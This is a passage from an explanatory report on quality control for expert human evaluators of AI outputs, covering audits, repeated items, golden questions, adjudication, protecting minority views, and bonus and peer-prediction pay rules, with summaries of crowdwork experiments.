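An audit with $\bar{c} = 0.3$ needs so many items because the two lawyers' match rates differ by only three percentage points. The second row uses a match rate of 77.5%, the rate at which the HealthBench physicians agreed. With $\delta = 0.1$, the developer would show 107 pairs twice and pass a lawyer whose answers match on at least 98 of them. An exact calculation gives error rates of about 4% and 6% for this test, so the approximation is good enough here.

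Using four sets of real preference data, Liu, Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about audits. In three of them, even an ideal test with access to everyone's true preferences would need 100 to 500 audited items to be reasonably reliable. If each evaluator judged 1,000 pairs a week and the developer checked her work weekly, auditors would have to redo a few hundred of those pairs. A developer that could afford this might as well hire the auditors to do the judging, but their work would then need checking too. In the fourth dataset, most preferences were clear, so an audit needed far fewer items.

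The case for repeated items depends on $\delta$ being small. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie and colleagues (2025) had people label the same texts again in four language tasks, and their answers were inconsistent about 25% of the time. If all of them had been careful, $\delta$ would be 0.5, and the developer would need 860 repeats instead of 107. Some were presumably careless, so the real figure is probably lower. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), five people rescored 60 images each after five months. Their new scores correlated with their old ones at 0.788, which is far from perfect but higher than the 0.673 correlation between different people's original scores.

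No one seems to have measured $\delta$ for lawyers or doctors who judge AI. The pathologists who reread borderline biopsies matched their own earlier reading only 53% of the time, which suggests that $\delta$ can be very large on hard cases. A developer can roughly estimate $\delta$ by having a few trusted experts judge some items twice.

### When one judgement takes an hour

Even 107 repeats are impractical for much expert work. They would take a lawyer almost three working weeks at an hour each, or almost five at the 109 minutes that GDPval's graders needed for a first grading. She would produce no new judgements in that time and would probably resent the repetition.

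A developer can settle for catching only the worst cases. With $\delta = 0.1$, about 24 repeats are enough to tell a careful evaluator from one who guesses half the time, and seven to detect one who always guesses. The developer could also spread 107 repeats over a panel of ten, which would show roughly how careful the panel is on average, but not who is careless.

*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes a way to check an evaluator's consistency without repeating any comparisons. If a lawyer prefers clause A to B and B to C, she should also prefer A to C. Someone who guesses on all three pairs will contradict herself a quarter of the time, compared with half the time on a repeated pair, so each test is less likely to catch guessing. But all three comparisons give the developer new judgements to use. The paper leaves testing the method to later work.

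How evaluators read could also indicate how careful they are. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded the reading behaviour of annotators who compared two chatbot responses. Those who agreed with each other were more likely to have reread the text, but those who went back and forth between the responses at least twice were more likely to disagree, perhaps because they couldn't decide. Agreement doesn't prove care, and if a developer rewarded rereading, evaluators would soon scroll just to appear to reread. Reading records are more useful for choosing whose work to audit, for example when someone submits a verdict on a 30-page contract after two minutes.

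Whichever check the developer uses, one failed test is weak grounds for removing someone. Suppose 90 of 100 evaluators are careful, the other ten guess on a fifth of the items, and the test misclassifies 5% of each group. On average, 4.5 careful evaluators and 9.5 careless ones will fail, so about a third of those who fail are careful. A careful evaluator who takes the test every month has a 46% chance of failing at least once in a year. Before removing someone who fails, the developer should test them again or ask an expert to read their comments.

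### Consistent but wrong

The main objection to self-consistency checks is that an evaluator can apply a bad rule consistently. One who always prefers the longer answer gives the same verdict every time she sees a pair, so her match rate is 100%, and she would also pass the transitivity test. Her match rate is higher than that of a careful lawyer who wavers on close calls, but her judgements may be worthless.

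An audit can catch a lawyer who always picks the longer clause, but slowly. If the auditor prefers the longer clause in 55% of pairs, she will agree with the auditor on 55% of them, while a careful lawyer would agree on 65%. The developer would need about 260 audited pairs to tell her from a careful lawyer. It would be quicker to give her a few pairs in which the longer clause has a fatal flaw.

The model also assumes that careless people guess at random, but many probably have a habit instead. Someone who always clicks the left-hand button is perfectly consistent if the developer repeats a pair in the same order, but contradicts herself every time if the developer swaps the outputs. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) swapped the outputs and left a substantial delay between showings. Its annotators' ratings changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points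 on a five-point scale, depending on the question. It also included pairs of identical responses to see whether people noticed.

Swapping the order of answers is impossible when the evaluator judges one answer at a time. A physician who marks every chatbot answer "acceptable" will be consistent, and if 90% of the answers are acceptable, she will also match a perfect auditor on 90% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches by chance, would be 0. But kappa can also be 0 when both people have done their work properly. In *PairPref* (2026), a test of whether AI systems use stored information about a user at the right times, two annotators checked 200 pairs. One accepted all of them and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but kappa was 0. When nearly everything is acceptable, neither number shows whether an evaluator would notice the exceptions, so the developer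 has to add more bad answers to the sample.

**Memory** makes repeated items less informative. A doctor may remember an unusual patient and repeat her earlier verdict. If she did this on half the repeats, the match rates in the example would rise from 95% to 97.5% for a careful evaluator and from 86% to 93% for one who guesses on a fifth. The developer would then need about 226 repeats instead of 107. A longer gap between showings helps, but some evaluators won't return for the second one. In the image study, one of the six original annotators didn't return after five months. An expert may also change her mind between showings for a good reason, such as a new clinical guideline.

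Neither check can detect **shared professional error**. Suppose 90% of physicians believe an outdated piece of advice. Both $p$ and $p_e$ are then 0.9 in favour of the wrong answer, so $c$ is 0.64. The audit would look more informative than usual because the evaluator and the auditor make the same mistake. To find such errors, the developer needs evidence from outside the group, such as patient outcomes, court decisions or an expert from a neighbouring specialty.

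An auditor, like an expert who reviews an AI's grade, should judge the item before she sees the first verdict, and then read the reasons for that verdict. The reasons can reveal a mistake even when the verdicts match. For example, two lawyers may both reject a clause, one because it excludes data leaks and the other because she has misread the date. If the developer wants an overall error rate, the auditor should sample items at random, then add some where a mistake would be especially dangerous.

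### Choosing golden questions

A golden question is like an audit item on which almost everyone agrees, so $c$ is close to 1. If careful evaluators get 95% of golden questions right, the developer needs about 107 golden questions to detect someone who guesses on a fifth of items, the same number as for repeats with $\delta = 0.1$. If careful evaluators never get a golden question wrong, 29 are enough, because someone who guesses on a fifth of items has less than a 5% chance of getting all 29 right.

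Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), most of whom also worked on the model above, argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that golden questions should meet two criteria. The answer has to be certain, since a wrong answer to a debatable question doesn't show whether someone was careless or had a different opinion. The question should also look like the ordinary items, because evaluators who can recognise it can be careful on it and guess on the rest.

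Liu, Cai and colleagues find such questions in a large set of pairs by using a reward model, a program that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. They select the pairs on which its predictions are most confident. In most of the six existing datasets they tried, the model's predictions matched the recorded preference for over 90% of the most confident tenth of pairs. They suggest that human experts then remove the unsuitable pairs.

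In medicine or law, experts should probably do more than agree with a reward model. The developer hired them because it can't rely on a model's judgement, and a reward model may be very confident simply because one answer is longer. Another way to check evaluators is to plant an error in an ordinary answer. For example, a chatbot's advice might recommend amoxicillin to a patient whose notes mention a penicillin allergy. Amoxicillin is a type of penicillin, so any physician who has read the notes should object. But if the allergy is always in the first line of the notes, evaluators will learn to check that line and skip the rest.

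The set also has to be fairly large. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend between a few dozen and a hundred questions, because evaluators can learn to recognise a small set. Experts on a project who share a group chat could do this within days. New golden questions cost more than repeats because experts have to spend time writing them.

Golden questions mostly test attention. A physician may catch every allergy planted in them and still be poor at judging whether a patient with vague chest pain should go to hospital, a question with no certain answer. Golden questions can also contain mistakes, so an evaluator who fails one should have a chance to explain her answer. If several good evaluators fail the same question, the developer should suspect that the question is wrong.

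### The Prolific experiment

Liu, Cai and colleagues tested the second criterion on 90 people from Prolific. Each person saw nine pairs of chatbot responses to questions such as how to cyberbully a classmate, and picked the safer response in each pair. Two of the pairs were golden questions. For 45 people, these looked like the rest. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence identifying the item as an attention check and giving the response to select. Everyone received a base payment, and those who got both golden questions right received a bonus of half that amount.

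The researchers then compared how people did on the seven ordinary pairs, which also had fairly clear answers.

| Type of golden question | Accuracy of those who got both right | Accuracy of those who got at least one wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked like an ordinary item | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contained an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

In this sample, the ordinary-looking questions were better at separating people who did well on the other items from people who did badly. The experiment doesn't show that a bonus makes people more careful, because everyone was offered the same bonus. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest that the ordinary-looking questions may also have influenced behaviour more strongly, but a larger gap between those who passed and those who failed isn't evidence of that.

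The difference between the two gaps is also small, and it could easily be due to chance. With seven ordinary pairs, one mistake lowers a person's score by 14 percentage points, so the 4.1-point difference is less than a third of one question. The paper's appendix describes the experiment in detail but includes no significance test. If, for example, a third of each group had failed and individual scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the difference would be almost seven points.

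The wording of the instructions may explain part of the difference. In one example in the appendix, someone asks how to use social media to make an ex feel bad. The general instructions told people to pick the safer response, but the added sentence told them to select the second response, which explains how to do it. Someone who followed the general instructions might have picked the first response and failed the attention check.

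Two golden questions are also very few. Someone who guesses on a fifth of the items would get both right about 81% of the time, so the group that passed probably included some careless people. The study is still a useful guide to design, and the argument for disguising golden questions makes sense without it. But the participants were online workers who judged short, fairly easy pairs. Another study would be needed to find out whether disguised questions work as well on cardiologists, who may be better at spotting them.

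### Settling disagreements

An audit will also find cases where two experts were both careful but still disagree. Someone then has to decide what to record, a step called *adjudication*. Usually, a third expert, often a more senior one, chooses. This produces one label per item, but it can hide why the experts disagreed, and what the developer should do depends on that reason.

Suppose two physicians disagree about whether a chatbot should have told a patient with a headache to go to hospital. If one missed a sentence about blurred vision, she can correct her verdict. If the conversation doesn't give the patient's age, a third opinion would only add another guess, and the developer should add the age or drop the item. If they interpret "urgent" differently, the developer should change the instructions. And if they have the same facts and instructions but weigh the risks differently, the profession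 itself may be divided.

The developer can find out which it is by showing each physician the other's written reasons, with the name removed, and asking whether she wants to change her verdict. An open discussion is quicker, but a junior doctor may give in to a senior one. The developer should keep the original verdicts, because the final ones will show more agreement than the experts reached on their own.

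Patterns across many items can also show whether disagreement comes from the task or the evaluators. The two annotators in *PairPref* agreed in 99% of 400 situations on whether a user's preference was relevant. When they had to pick all the acceptable replies, they chose exactly the same set in only 62%. The people and the material were the same, so the second task was probably harder or less clearly defined. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) collected labels for the same items several times, and in one dataset the same answer option produced the lowest agreement every time. In such a case, rewriting the option would probably help more than replacing the evaluators.

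If the profession is divided, the developer can record the split instead of choosing one answer. James describes *soft labels*, which keep the share of evaluators who gave each answer. If seven of ten physicians would send the patient to hospital, the label is 70% hospital and 30% home. A developer can train a model to reproduce these shares, or leave divided items out of a test that needs a single right answer. Soft labels need several experts per item, because disagreement between only two is weak evidence of how the whole profession is divided.

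### Keeping a correct minority

Checks that compare evaluators with their colleagues can penalise careful people whose training differs from the majority's. Suppose ten careful lawyers judge the same clauses, and two of them trained in a country where the law gives a different answer on 30% of the clauses. If there are no close calls, these two match the majority on 70%. With $\bar{c} = 1$, the audit formula gives $(1 + \eta)/2 = 0.7$, so $\eta = 0.4$. The developer would conclude that the two lawyers guess on 60% of the clauses, and might remove the only people who know that country's law.

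On the disputed clauses, a careful lawyer from the minority looks worse than someone who guesses. If she would choose one clause 90% of the time and the auditor would choose the other 90% of the time, $c$ is −0.64 and they match only 18% of the time, whereas someone who guesses would match the auditor 50% of the time. She would pass a self-consistency check, because she gives the same answers when she sees the same clauses again.

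*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) proposes a statistical model to deal with this problem. Standard models jointly estimate the right answer to each item and each annotator's reliability, and they treat departures from the consensus as errors. NUTMEG also estimates each annotator's reliability, with a number much like $\eta$, but it allows each group of annotators to have its own right answer. It therefore doesn't mark down an annotator who agrees with her group for disagreeing with everyone else.

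Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data, where they knew the true answers. They created 150 annotators, a fifth of whom belonged to a minority group, and 500 items with five labels each. As the share of items that divided the two groups increased, majority voting and four earlier models got more of the minority's answers wrong. NUTMEG recovered most of them and did almost as well as before on the majority's answers. Its estimates of annotators' reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, the earlier model it most resembles.

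The simulation favoured NUTMEG because the simulated annotators matched its assumptions. Everyone in a group held the same opinion on every item, and the researchers knew who belonged to which group. Real lawyers from the same country disagree with each other, and the developer may not know which differences between them matter. The minority's opinions were also harder to estimate because it supplied few labels. With five annotators per item and a minority of 20%, about a third of the items would have no minority annotator.

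Most expert panels are too small for this kind of statistics, but the developer can read the experts' explanations. Careless mistakes tend to be scattered and poorly explained, while a knowledgeable dissenter usually disagrees on particular topics and can say why. The developer should therefore use repeated items, golden questions and the quality of an expert's reasons to decide whether to remove her. Disagreement with colleagues should only prompt a closer look. If one toxicologist out of ten objects to a chatbot's advice about an overdose, the developer should show her reasons to the other nine before counting votes.

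## Paying bonuses for measured quality

A developer that uses golden questions, repeated items and audits to expose careless evaluators can also tie pay to the results, so that careful work earns more. With an hourly rate alone, a lawyer who skims the last ten pages of a contract is paid the same rate as one who reads them.

Economists analyse this kind of moral hazard with the *principal-agent model*, in which a principal (here, the developer) pays an agent (the evaluator) for work that the principal can't fully observe. The developer announces a pay rule. The evaluator decides whether to accept it and, if she does, how much care to take. The developer then sees the result of a check, which depends on both her care and luck, and pays her according to the rule.

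### Two conditions on the pay rule

Liu, Wang and colleagues apply the model to people who compare chatbot answers. As before, $\eta$ is the evaluator's level of care, from 0 (always guessing) to 1 (always careful). Let $D$ be the results of the check, $w(D)$ the payment, $G(w)$ what that money is worth to her, and $C(\eta)$ what the care costs her in time and tiredness. If $U_0$ is what she would get from turning the work down, she accepts only if

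$$\mathbb{E}[G(w(D)) \mid \eta] - C(\eta) \ge U_0$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the luck in the check. This is the participation condition. The incentive condition is that she chooses the care that suits her best:

$$\eta \text{ maximises } \mathbb{E}[G(w(D)) \mid \eta] - C(\eta)$$

The developer's payoff is $\mu(\eta) - w(D)$, where $\mu(\eta)$ is the value of her judgements to it, and it chooses the pay rule that maximizes its average payoff. If it could see $\eta$ directly, it could promise to pay only for the level of care it wanted, and the incentive condition would no longer matter. The loss from relying on a noisy check is the difference between the developer's average payoff in that case and its average payoff with the check.

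### A bonus for nine out of ten

Suppose a developer mixes ten golden questions into a week's work and pays a bonus for at least nine correct answers. A careful evaluator gets each one right 95% of the time, and a careless one 75% of the time. All the numbers in this example are invented. The careful evaluator earns the bonus with probability

$$0.95^{10} + 10 \times 0.95^9 \times 0.05 \approx 0.914$$

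and the careless one with probability 0.244. If being careful costs the evaluator the equivalent of $100, a bonus of $B$ is worth the effort when

$$(0.914 - 0.244)\,B \ge \$100$$

so the bonus has to be about $150. At exactly $150, she would be only about 50 cents better off by being careful, so a sensible developer would offer somewhat more.

The bonus doesn't have to raise the developer's total bill. If the lawyer could earn $400 elsewhere in the same time, the participation condition requires a base payment of at least $363, because the $150 bonus brings her $137 on average and working carefully costs her $100 in effort. The developer then pays $500 on average, which is what her time and effort are worth. But she has to believe she will usually pass, because a lawyer who doubts it will compare the $363 with the $400 and decline.

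Careful evaluators can also lose their bonus through bad luck. About 9% of them fail the test, while 24% of careless evaluators pass and collect the bonus. In a panel of ten careful evaluators tested weekly, at least one will lose the bonus in about six weeks out of ten.

### Choosing how careful to be

The example so far gives the evaluator only two options, but she could also read most of the documents properly and skim the rest. Suppose that raising her accuracy from 75% to $a$ costs her

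$$\$100 \times \left(\frac{a - 0.75}{0.20}\right)^2$$

Full care still costs $100, but the last few percentage points of accuracy cost much more than the first few. With a $150 bonus, she now does best by aiming for about 86% accuracy. She passes only 60% of the time, but the effort costs her $32, so she nets $57 on average instead of $37. To make 95% her best choice, the developer would have to offer a bonus of about $335.

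A developer that worries about failing careful people might lower the pass mark to eight out of ten. An evaluator with 95% accuracy would then pass 99% of the time. But she would still pass 97% of the time with 93% accuracy, so she would have little reason to make the extra effort. The developer would have to offer a bonus of about $1,590 to keep her at 95%. With a pass-or-fail bonus, a developer has to choose between a strict test that careful people sometimes fail and an easy one that gives them little reason to stay careful.

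### Pay that rises with each correct answer

The alternative is a *linear contract*, under which pay rises in proportion to measured quality. For example, the developer could pay $2,050 for the week, minus $100 for each golden question the evaluator gets wrong. Each percentage point of accuracy is then worth $10 to her on average, whatever her current accuracy. She aims for 95%, where $10 just compensates her for the effort of gaining the last point. The table compares this contract with a $335 pass-or-fail bonus plus a base payment that brings average pay to the same $2,000.

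| Golden questions wrong | Chance at 95% accuracy | Pass-or-fail pay | Linear pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | $2,029 | $2,050 |
| One | 32% | $2,029 | $1,950 |
| Two | 7% | $1,694 | $1,850 |
| Standard deviation of pay | – | $94 | $69 |

Evaluators take the same care for the same average pay under both rules, but their income varies more under pass-or-fail. Most people prefer a predictable income and will accept a variable one only if it is higher on average. The extra pay they want is roughly proportional to the variance (the square of the standard deviation), which is almost twice as high for the pass-or-fail bonus.

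Liu, Wang and colleagues prove how the developer's loss shrinks as it checks more items. With $n$ checked items, the loss is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n \log n}} \text{ for pass-or-fail pay, and } \frac{1}{n} \text{ for linear pay}$$

The paper also proves that no pay rule can make the loss shrink faster than $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of checked items. Going from 100 checked items to 400 cuts the loss to a quarter under linear pay, but only to about 44% under pass-or-fail pay. To cut the loss to a tenth of its level at 100 items, the developer would need 1,000 items with linear pay and about 5,400 with pass-or-fail.

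### Why a longer test helps less than expected

An evaluator who is almost certain to pass a test can save effort at very little risk. Liu, Cai and colleagues describe how she therefore reduces her effort until her accuracy is just above the pass mark. She can get closer to it on a longer test, because luck matters less. With $n$ questions, her distance from the pass mark shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\log n / n}$, and she still fails with a probability proportional to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$. If her accuracy stayed fixed above the pass mark, as it would in an ordinary statistical test, where the thing being tested doesn't react to the test, her chance of failing would fall exponentially as the developer added questions. The developer can move the pass mark to keep her care at the level it wants, but her accuracy will still be just above it.

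Linear pay has no such threshold. Each percentage point of accuracy earns her the same amount whether she is at 80% or 94%, so extra questions only reduce the effect of luck on her bonus.

A more informative check reduces the loss too. If an evaluator passes each item with probability $(1 + c\eta)/2$, the information the item gives about her care is

$$I = \frac{c^2}{1 - c^2\eta^2}$$

and the loss under linear pay is proportional to $1/(In)$. Take the earlier examples of an audit where experts often disagree, with $c = 0.3$, and repeated items that a careful evaluator answers the same way 95% of the time, with $c = 0.9$. At $\eta = 0.8$, $I$ is about 0.096 for the audit and 1.68 for the repeats. A developer that bases pay on the audit would need to check about 18 times as many items for the same loss.

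### Which assumptions matter

The gap between the two contracts depends on the evaluator disliking risk. If she cares only about her average pay, a linear contract works as well as it would if the developer could observe her care perfectly, even if the developer checks only one item. Someone who receives hundreds of small payments a month may roughly fit that assumption, but it is less plausible for a physician whose whole monthly bonus depends on ten questions.

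The ranking also depends on effort being a sliding scale. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite a proof by Frick and colleagues (2023) that if people can choose only among a few fixed levels of effort, the loss from pass-or-fail pay shrinks exponentially, and no other rule does better. Most evaluation work is probably closer to a sliding scale, but a pass-or-fail bonus may work well for yes-or-no choices, such as whether to open the patient's test results.

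Both results assume that the developer knows how burdensome the evaluator finds careful work and what she could earn elsewhere. Developers usually have to guess at both. The results also assume that the evaluator understands the pay rule well enough to respond to it in her own best interest. The rates describe what happens as $n$ becomes large, so with only ten golden questions a week, a direct comparison like the one in the table is more useful.

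### What bonuses did for online workers

Most experiments on paying for quality used Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (Mason and Watts, 2009) reports two experiments there in which people who were paid more did more work but not better work. Better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no more motivated than the others.

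The form of payment did make a difference. A quota, which pays only for a completed batch, produced better work for less money than a comparable piece rate, which pays for each unit. This is consistent with the theory, even though a quota is a kind of pass-or-fail rule. The theory's objection to pass-or-fail pay is about luck in the check, which plays little part in a quota because a worker can often see whether she has filled it. An evaluator can't see how she did on hidden golden questions.

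*Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) tested fourteen ways of motivating Mechanical Turk workers on a task that involved judging content, including a promise of future work, appeals to do the right thing, rewards for accuracy and fines for errors. Workers in the control group averaged 2.08 correct answers, according to the researchers' summary, quoted in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011). The two best schemes raised that average by almost half an answer. One fined workers for disagreeing with others, and the other was Bayesian truth serum, which the next section explains. Purely social appeals had no measurable effect.

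Plain rewards for accuracy didn't do much either, but the bonuses were only three cents on top of a base payment of 30 cents. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) suggest in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* that this was too little, and their own experiments support this explanation.

In their main experiment, the researchers had 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States proofread an article with 20 inserted typos. Everyone got 50 cents. One group could also earn a $1 bonus by finding at least 75% of the typos that other workers found, and another got the extra dollar regardless. Both groups found about 1.3 more typos on average than workers who were offered no extra money. Many workers missed the bonus target, so the conditional bonus cost 47 cents per worker, or about 36 cents per additional typo found, compared with about 77 cents for the unconditional dollar.

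The unconditional dollar helped, even though Mason and Watts had found no effect of higher pay on quality. Ho and colleagues think that workers were afraid of having their work rejected, which on Mechanical Turk means no pay and a damaged record, and that the extra money gave them more to lose. When the researchers promised to accept the work of anyone who found a single typo, workers without a bonus found 1.5 fewer typos.

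In a follow-up with smaller bonuses, five cents made little difference. An extra dollar led people to find about 1.4 more typos on average, with diminishing returns. Targets of 25% and 75% worked about equally well, although the result for 25% was statistically weaker. A target of 100% had no clear effect, perhaps because some people gave up.

Evaluators may do more if they don't know exactly where the pass mark is, because they can't settle just above it. Workers with a target of 25% of the typos found 1.9 more than workers with a target of at least five. The two targets were practically the same, since there were 20 typos, but the workers given the percentage didn't know the total and may have thought they needed more than five. However, the workers with the five-typo target didn't stop reading any earlier than the others, so the explanation may be different.

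### When the fear of losing the work is enough

Ho and colleagues build these beliefs into the principal-agent model. Let $p$ be the base payment and $b$ the bonus. Suppose a worker can do either good or poor work, that good work costs her an extra $\Delta c$, and that she thinks it raises her chances of receiving the base payment and the bonus by $\Delta P_{\text{base}}$ and $\Delta P_{\text{bonus}}$. The bonus changes her behaviour only if

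$$p\,\Delta P_{\text{base}} < \Delta c < p\,\Delta P_{\text{base}} + b\,\Delta P_{\text{bonus}}$$

If the left-hand inequality fails, she would do good work anyway. If the right-hand one fails, the bonus isn't worth the trouble.

The same reasoning applies to experts who could lose a well-paid project. Suppose a lawyer would lose $1,000 of income if the platform dropped her, and believes that careless work raises the chance of this by 15 percentage points. Careless work would then cost her $150 in expected income. If careful work costs her $100, she already has reason to do it, and a bonus would only increase the developer's costs. This illustration suggests that bonuses are more useful where evaluators see little risk of removal, for example because a project is about to end.

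### Limited by effort or by skill

A bonus can only improve work that people could do better by trying harder. Ho and colleagues call such tasks effort-responsive. To test the idea, they compared four tasks, using the time workers spent as a rough measure of effort. Each task had a base payment of 50 cents and a bonus of $1.

| Task | Workers | Extra quality per minute spent | Effect of the bonus |
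|---|---|---|---|
| Finding typos | 1,000 | 0.42 typos | 1.3 more typos |
| Spotting differences between pairs of images | 800 invited | 0.17 pairs | Clear improvement |
| Transcribing handwriting | 220 | None detected | None detected |
| Transcribing accented speech | 400 | None detected | None detected |

In the image task, workers who could earn the bonus by judging 80% of the pairs correctly did better even than workers guaranteed $1.50. Bonuses didn't improve the work in the other two tasks, for different reasons. Workers without a bonus already transcribed 95.2% of the handwritten words correctly, so they had little room to improve. They got only 75.4% of the words right in the recordings of heavily accented speech. Offering $1 for reaching any of three targets made no difference there, because money doesn't help people make out words they can't understand.

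Laboratory research has produced similar results. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), as summarised by Ho and colleagues, reviewed 74 papers and found that performance pay raised average results in tasks where effort helps, such as recalling information, clerical work and some kinds of problem-solving. The wheelchair-access study by Laux and colleagues is consistent with this finding, because its bonus clearly helped only the people who had the full rules.

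Expert evaluation often requires both effort and skill within the same item. A physician who reads a chatbot's advice needs effort to notice a penicillin allergy on the third page of the notes, but needs skill to decide whether vague chest pain is an emergency. A bonus should make the physician more likely to notice the allergy, but should do little to improve their judgment about the chest pain. For problems of skill, the developer would do better to spend the money on clearer instructions, a second opinion or a cardiologist.

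Even where a bonus can't improve anyone's work, it may change who stays. In the nine-out-of-ten example, suppose a dermatologist gets 75% of cardiac questions right however hard she tries. She earns an average of $37 from a $150 bonus, while a cardiologist who gets 95% right earns $137, so the dermatologist has more reason to move to another project. Her leaving helps the developer only if the golden questions test the skill it needs.

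Ho and colleagues suggest that before offering a bonus, the developer pay a few people a fixed amount and check whether those who spend longer on the task do better work. This pilot could mislead when the workers are experts. A physician may be slow because she is thorough or because she lacks the knowledge the task requires, and the most experienced physician may be both the fastest and the most accurate. A better pilot would pay experts to recheck a random selection of their own verdicts. If they correct many errors, more effort helps, and a bonus might too.

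### Double or nothing

A bonus for correct answers encourages people to guess when they don't know. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, propose a rule that pays evaluators to skip those questions instead. The developer first chooses a threshold $T$, the lowest confidence at which it wants an answer. With $G$ golden questions and a maximum payment of $M$, the evaluator gets

$$M\,T^G \times s_1 \times s_2 \times \dots \times s_G$$

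where each score $s_i$ is $1/T$ for a correct answer, 1 for a skipped question and 0 for a wrong answer. In Shah and Zhou's example, $T$ is 50%, $G$ is 3 and $M$ is 80 cents. The payment starts at 10 cents and doubles with each correct answer, but a single wrong answer reduces it to nothing.

If the evaluator is right with probability $q$, answering multiplies her expected payment by $q/T$, while skipping leaves it unchanged, so she gains from answering only when $q$ is above $T$. Shah and Zhou prove that this is the only rule with this property that pays the minimum to anyone whose attempted answers are all wrong.

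It also pays guessers little. If each question has two options, someone who answers all three at random earns 10 cents on average. A rule that adds up separate rewards for each question can also get people to skip at the right times, but it would pay the same guesser 40 cents.

Shah and Zhou compared their rule with ordinary payment per correct answer in nine Mechanical Turk tasks, such as recognising images and transcribing speech. They also tested a version that asked workers how confident they were. Each version of each task had 35 workers, for a total of 945 completed tasks. Under the new rules, workers made far fewer errors on the questions they chose to answer, and the total cost was similar. When the researchers combined several workers' answers by majority vote in the five multiple-choice tasks, the version with skipping usually had fewer errors, often half as many or less. Shah and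 Zhou call the experiments preliminary. Workers on ordinary pay had no skip button, so part of the improvement may have come from the button rather than the payment rule.

The rule's harshness is a serious problem for experts. With ten golden questions, a lawyer who is right 95% of the time and answers everything has a 40% chance of getting nothing. Shah and Zhou assume in their main analysis that people care only about average pay. They argue that crowd workers do tens or hundreds of tasks a day for a few tens of cents each, so good and bad luck soon cancel out. Luck evens out more slowly for a lawyer with one $500 payment at stake each week, so she may skip questions she is 90% sure about, even if the developer wanted an answer from anyone who was at least 80% sure. Shah and Zhou extend the rule to people who dislike risk, but the developer would need to know how much they dislike it. A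 gentler option is to pay a fixed amount for a correct answer, 80% of that amount for a skipped question and nothing for a wrong answer, then add up the results. This gives the same incentive to skip below 80% confidence, though it pays more to people who guess or skip everything.

### Would a bonus work on professionals?

None of these experiments offered professionals a bonus for judging AI well. The ScholarEval study paid an extra $10 for completed comments, and Liu, Cai and colleagues paid their bonus for golden questions to online workers.

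Related research on AI has the same gap. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies, published up to 2023, in which crowd workers made decisions with an AI's help. About half of the studies described a bonus, and most gave no reason for the amounts they paid.

Professionals may respond differently to bonuses. In the main experiment by Ho and colleagues, a $1 bonus tripled a proofreader's pay, but few developers would offer a cardiologist a bonus that large relative to base pay. Doctors may also resent a bonus for doing what they see as their duty, although there was little sign of such crowding out in the referee trials. Professionals' tasks also take longer, which may affect how they respond to a raise. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment on oDesk, a marketplace for larger freelance jobs, where workers who were promised $3 an hour and then unexpectedly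 got $4 did better work than those promised $4 from the start. Ho and colleagues found no such effect in their image task, but that task took under nine minutes, while the oDesk job took about three hours. Expert evaluation is closer in length to the oDesk job, so a surprise raise may be worth testing alongside a bonus.

A developer with a large enough panel could run the test itself by offering a random half of its experts a linear bonus based on golden questions, then comparing the two halves on other hidden questions that don't affect pay. If it compared them on the golden questions, it might only learn that experts had become better at spotting those questions. It would need about 680 judgements from each half, or 34 from each of 20 experts, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 85% to 90%. The real number would be higher because each expert's mistakes tend to be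 similar.

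## Rewarding honest judgement when no correct answer is known

A bonus based on golden questions works only where the developer knows the answers. But developers need physicians most for questions nobody has answered, such as whether a chatbot was right to tell a patient with vague chest pain to wait until Monday. For these questions, the developer can only compare one physician's judgement with another's. *Peer prediction* is a family of payment rules that reward each judgement according to how it relates to other people's. In theory, honest reporting earns the most under several of these rules, but participants in experiments have often found dishonest strategies that earn more.

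### Paying for agreement

The simplest rule pays two physicians whenever they give the same verdict. Suppose they mark chatbot answers "safe" or "unsafe" and agree 80% of the time when both are honest. If both always say "safe", they agree 100% of the time without reading the answers.

The rule can make lying profitable even when the colleague is honest. In the earlier example, two physicians each accept 90 of 100 answers and match on 84. Each rejects ten answers, but they have only two of those in common. When one of them finds an answer dangerous, she will match her colleague 20% of the time if she rejects it and 80% of the time if she accepts it. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes the same problem on eBay, where a buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller still expects the next buyer to be happy. A developer that pays for agreement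 would lose the rare warnings it hired physicians to give.

### Subtracting the agreement one would expect anyway

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, propose a rule for crowd workers and for students who grade each other's homework. An evaluator's reward for an item is

$$R = A - B$$

where $A$ is 1 if she and a colleague agree on that item and 0 if they don't, and $B$ is how often their answers to *different* items match. If both physicians say "safe" 70% of the time, their answers to unrelated items match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Honest physicians who agree 80% of the time therefore earn 0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22 per answer on average. Two physicians who always say "safe" earn 1 − 1 = 0, and so do two who say "safe" at random 70% of the time. The average reward is the top half of Cohen's kappa.

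The developer needs only one extra answer from each physician to calculate $B$. Suppose two physicians both judged conversation 1, the first also judged conversation 2, and the second also judged conversation 3. The first physician gains a point if they agree on conversation 1 and loses a point if the first's verdict on conversation 2 matches the second's on conversation 3. To avoid negative payments, the developer can add a point for every item.

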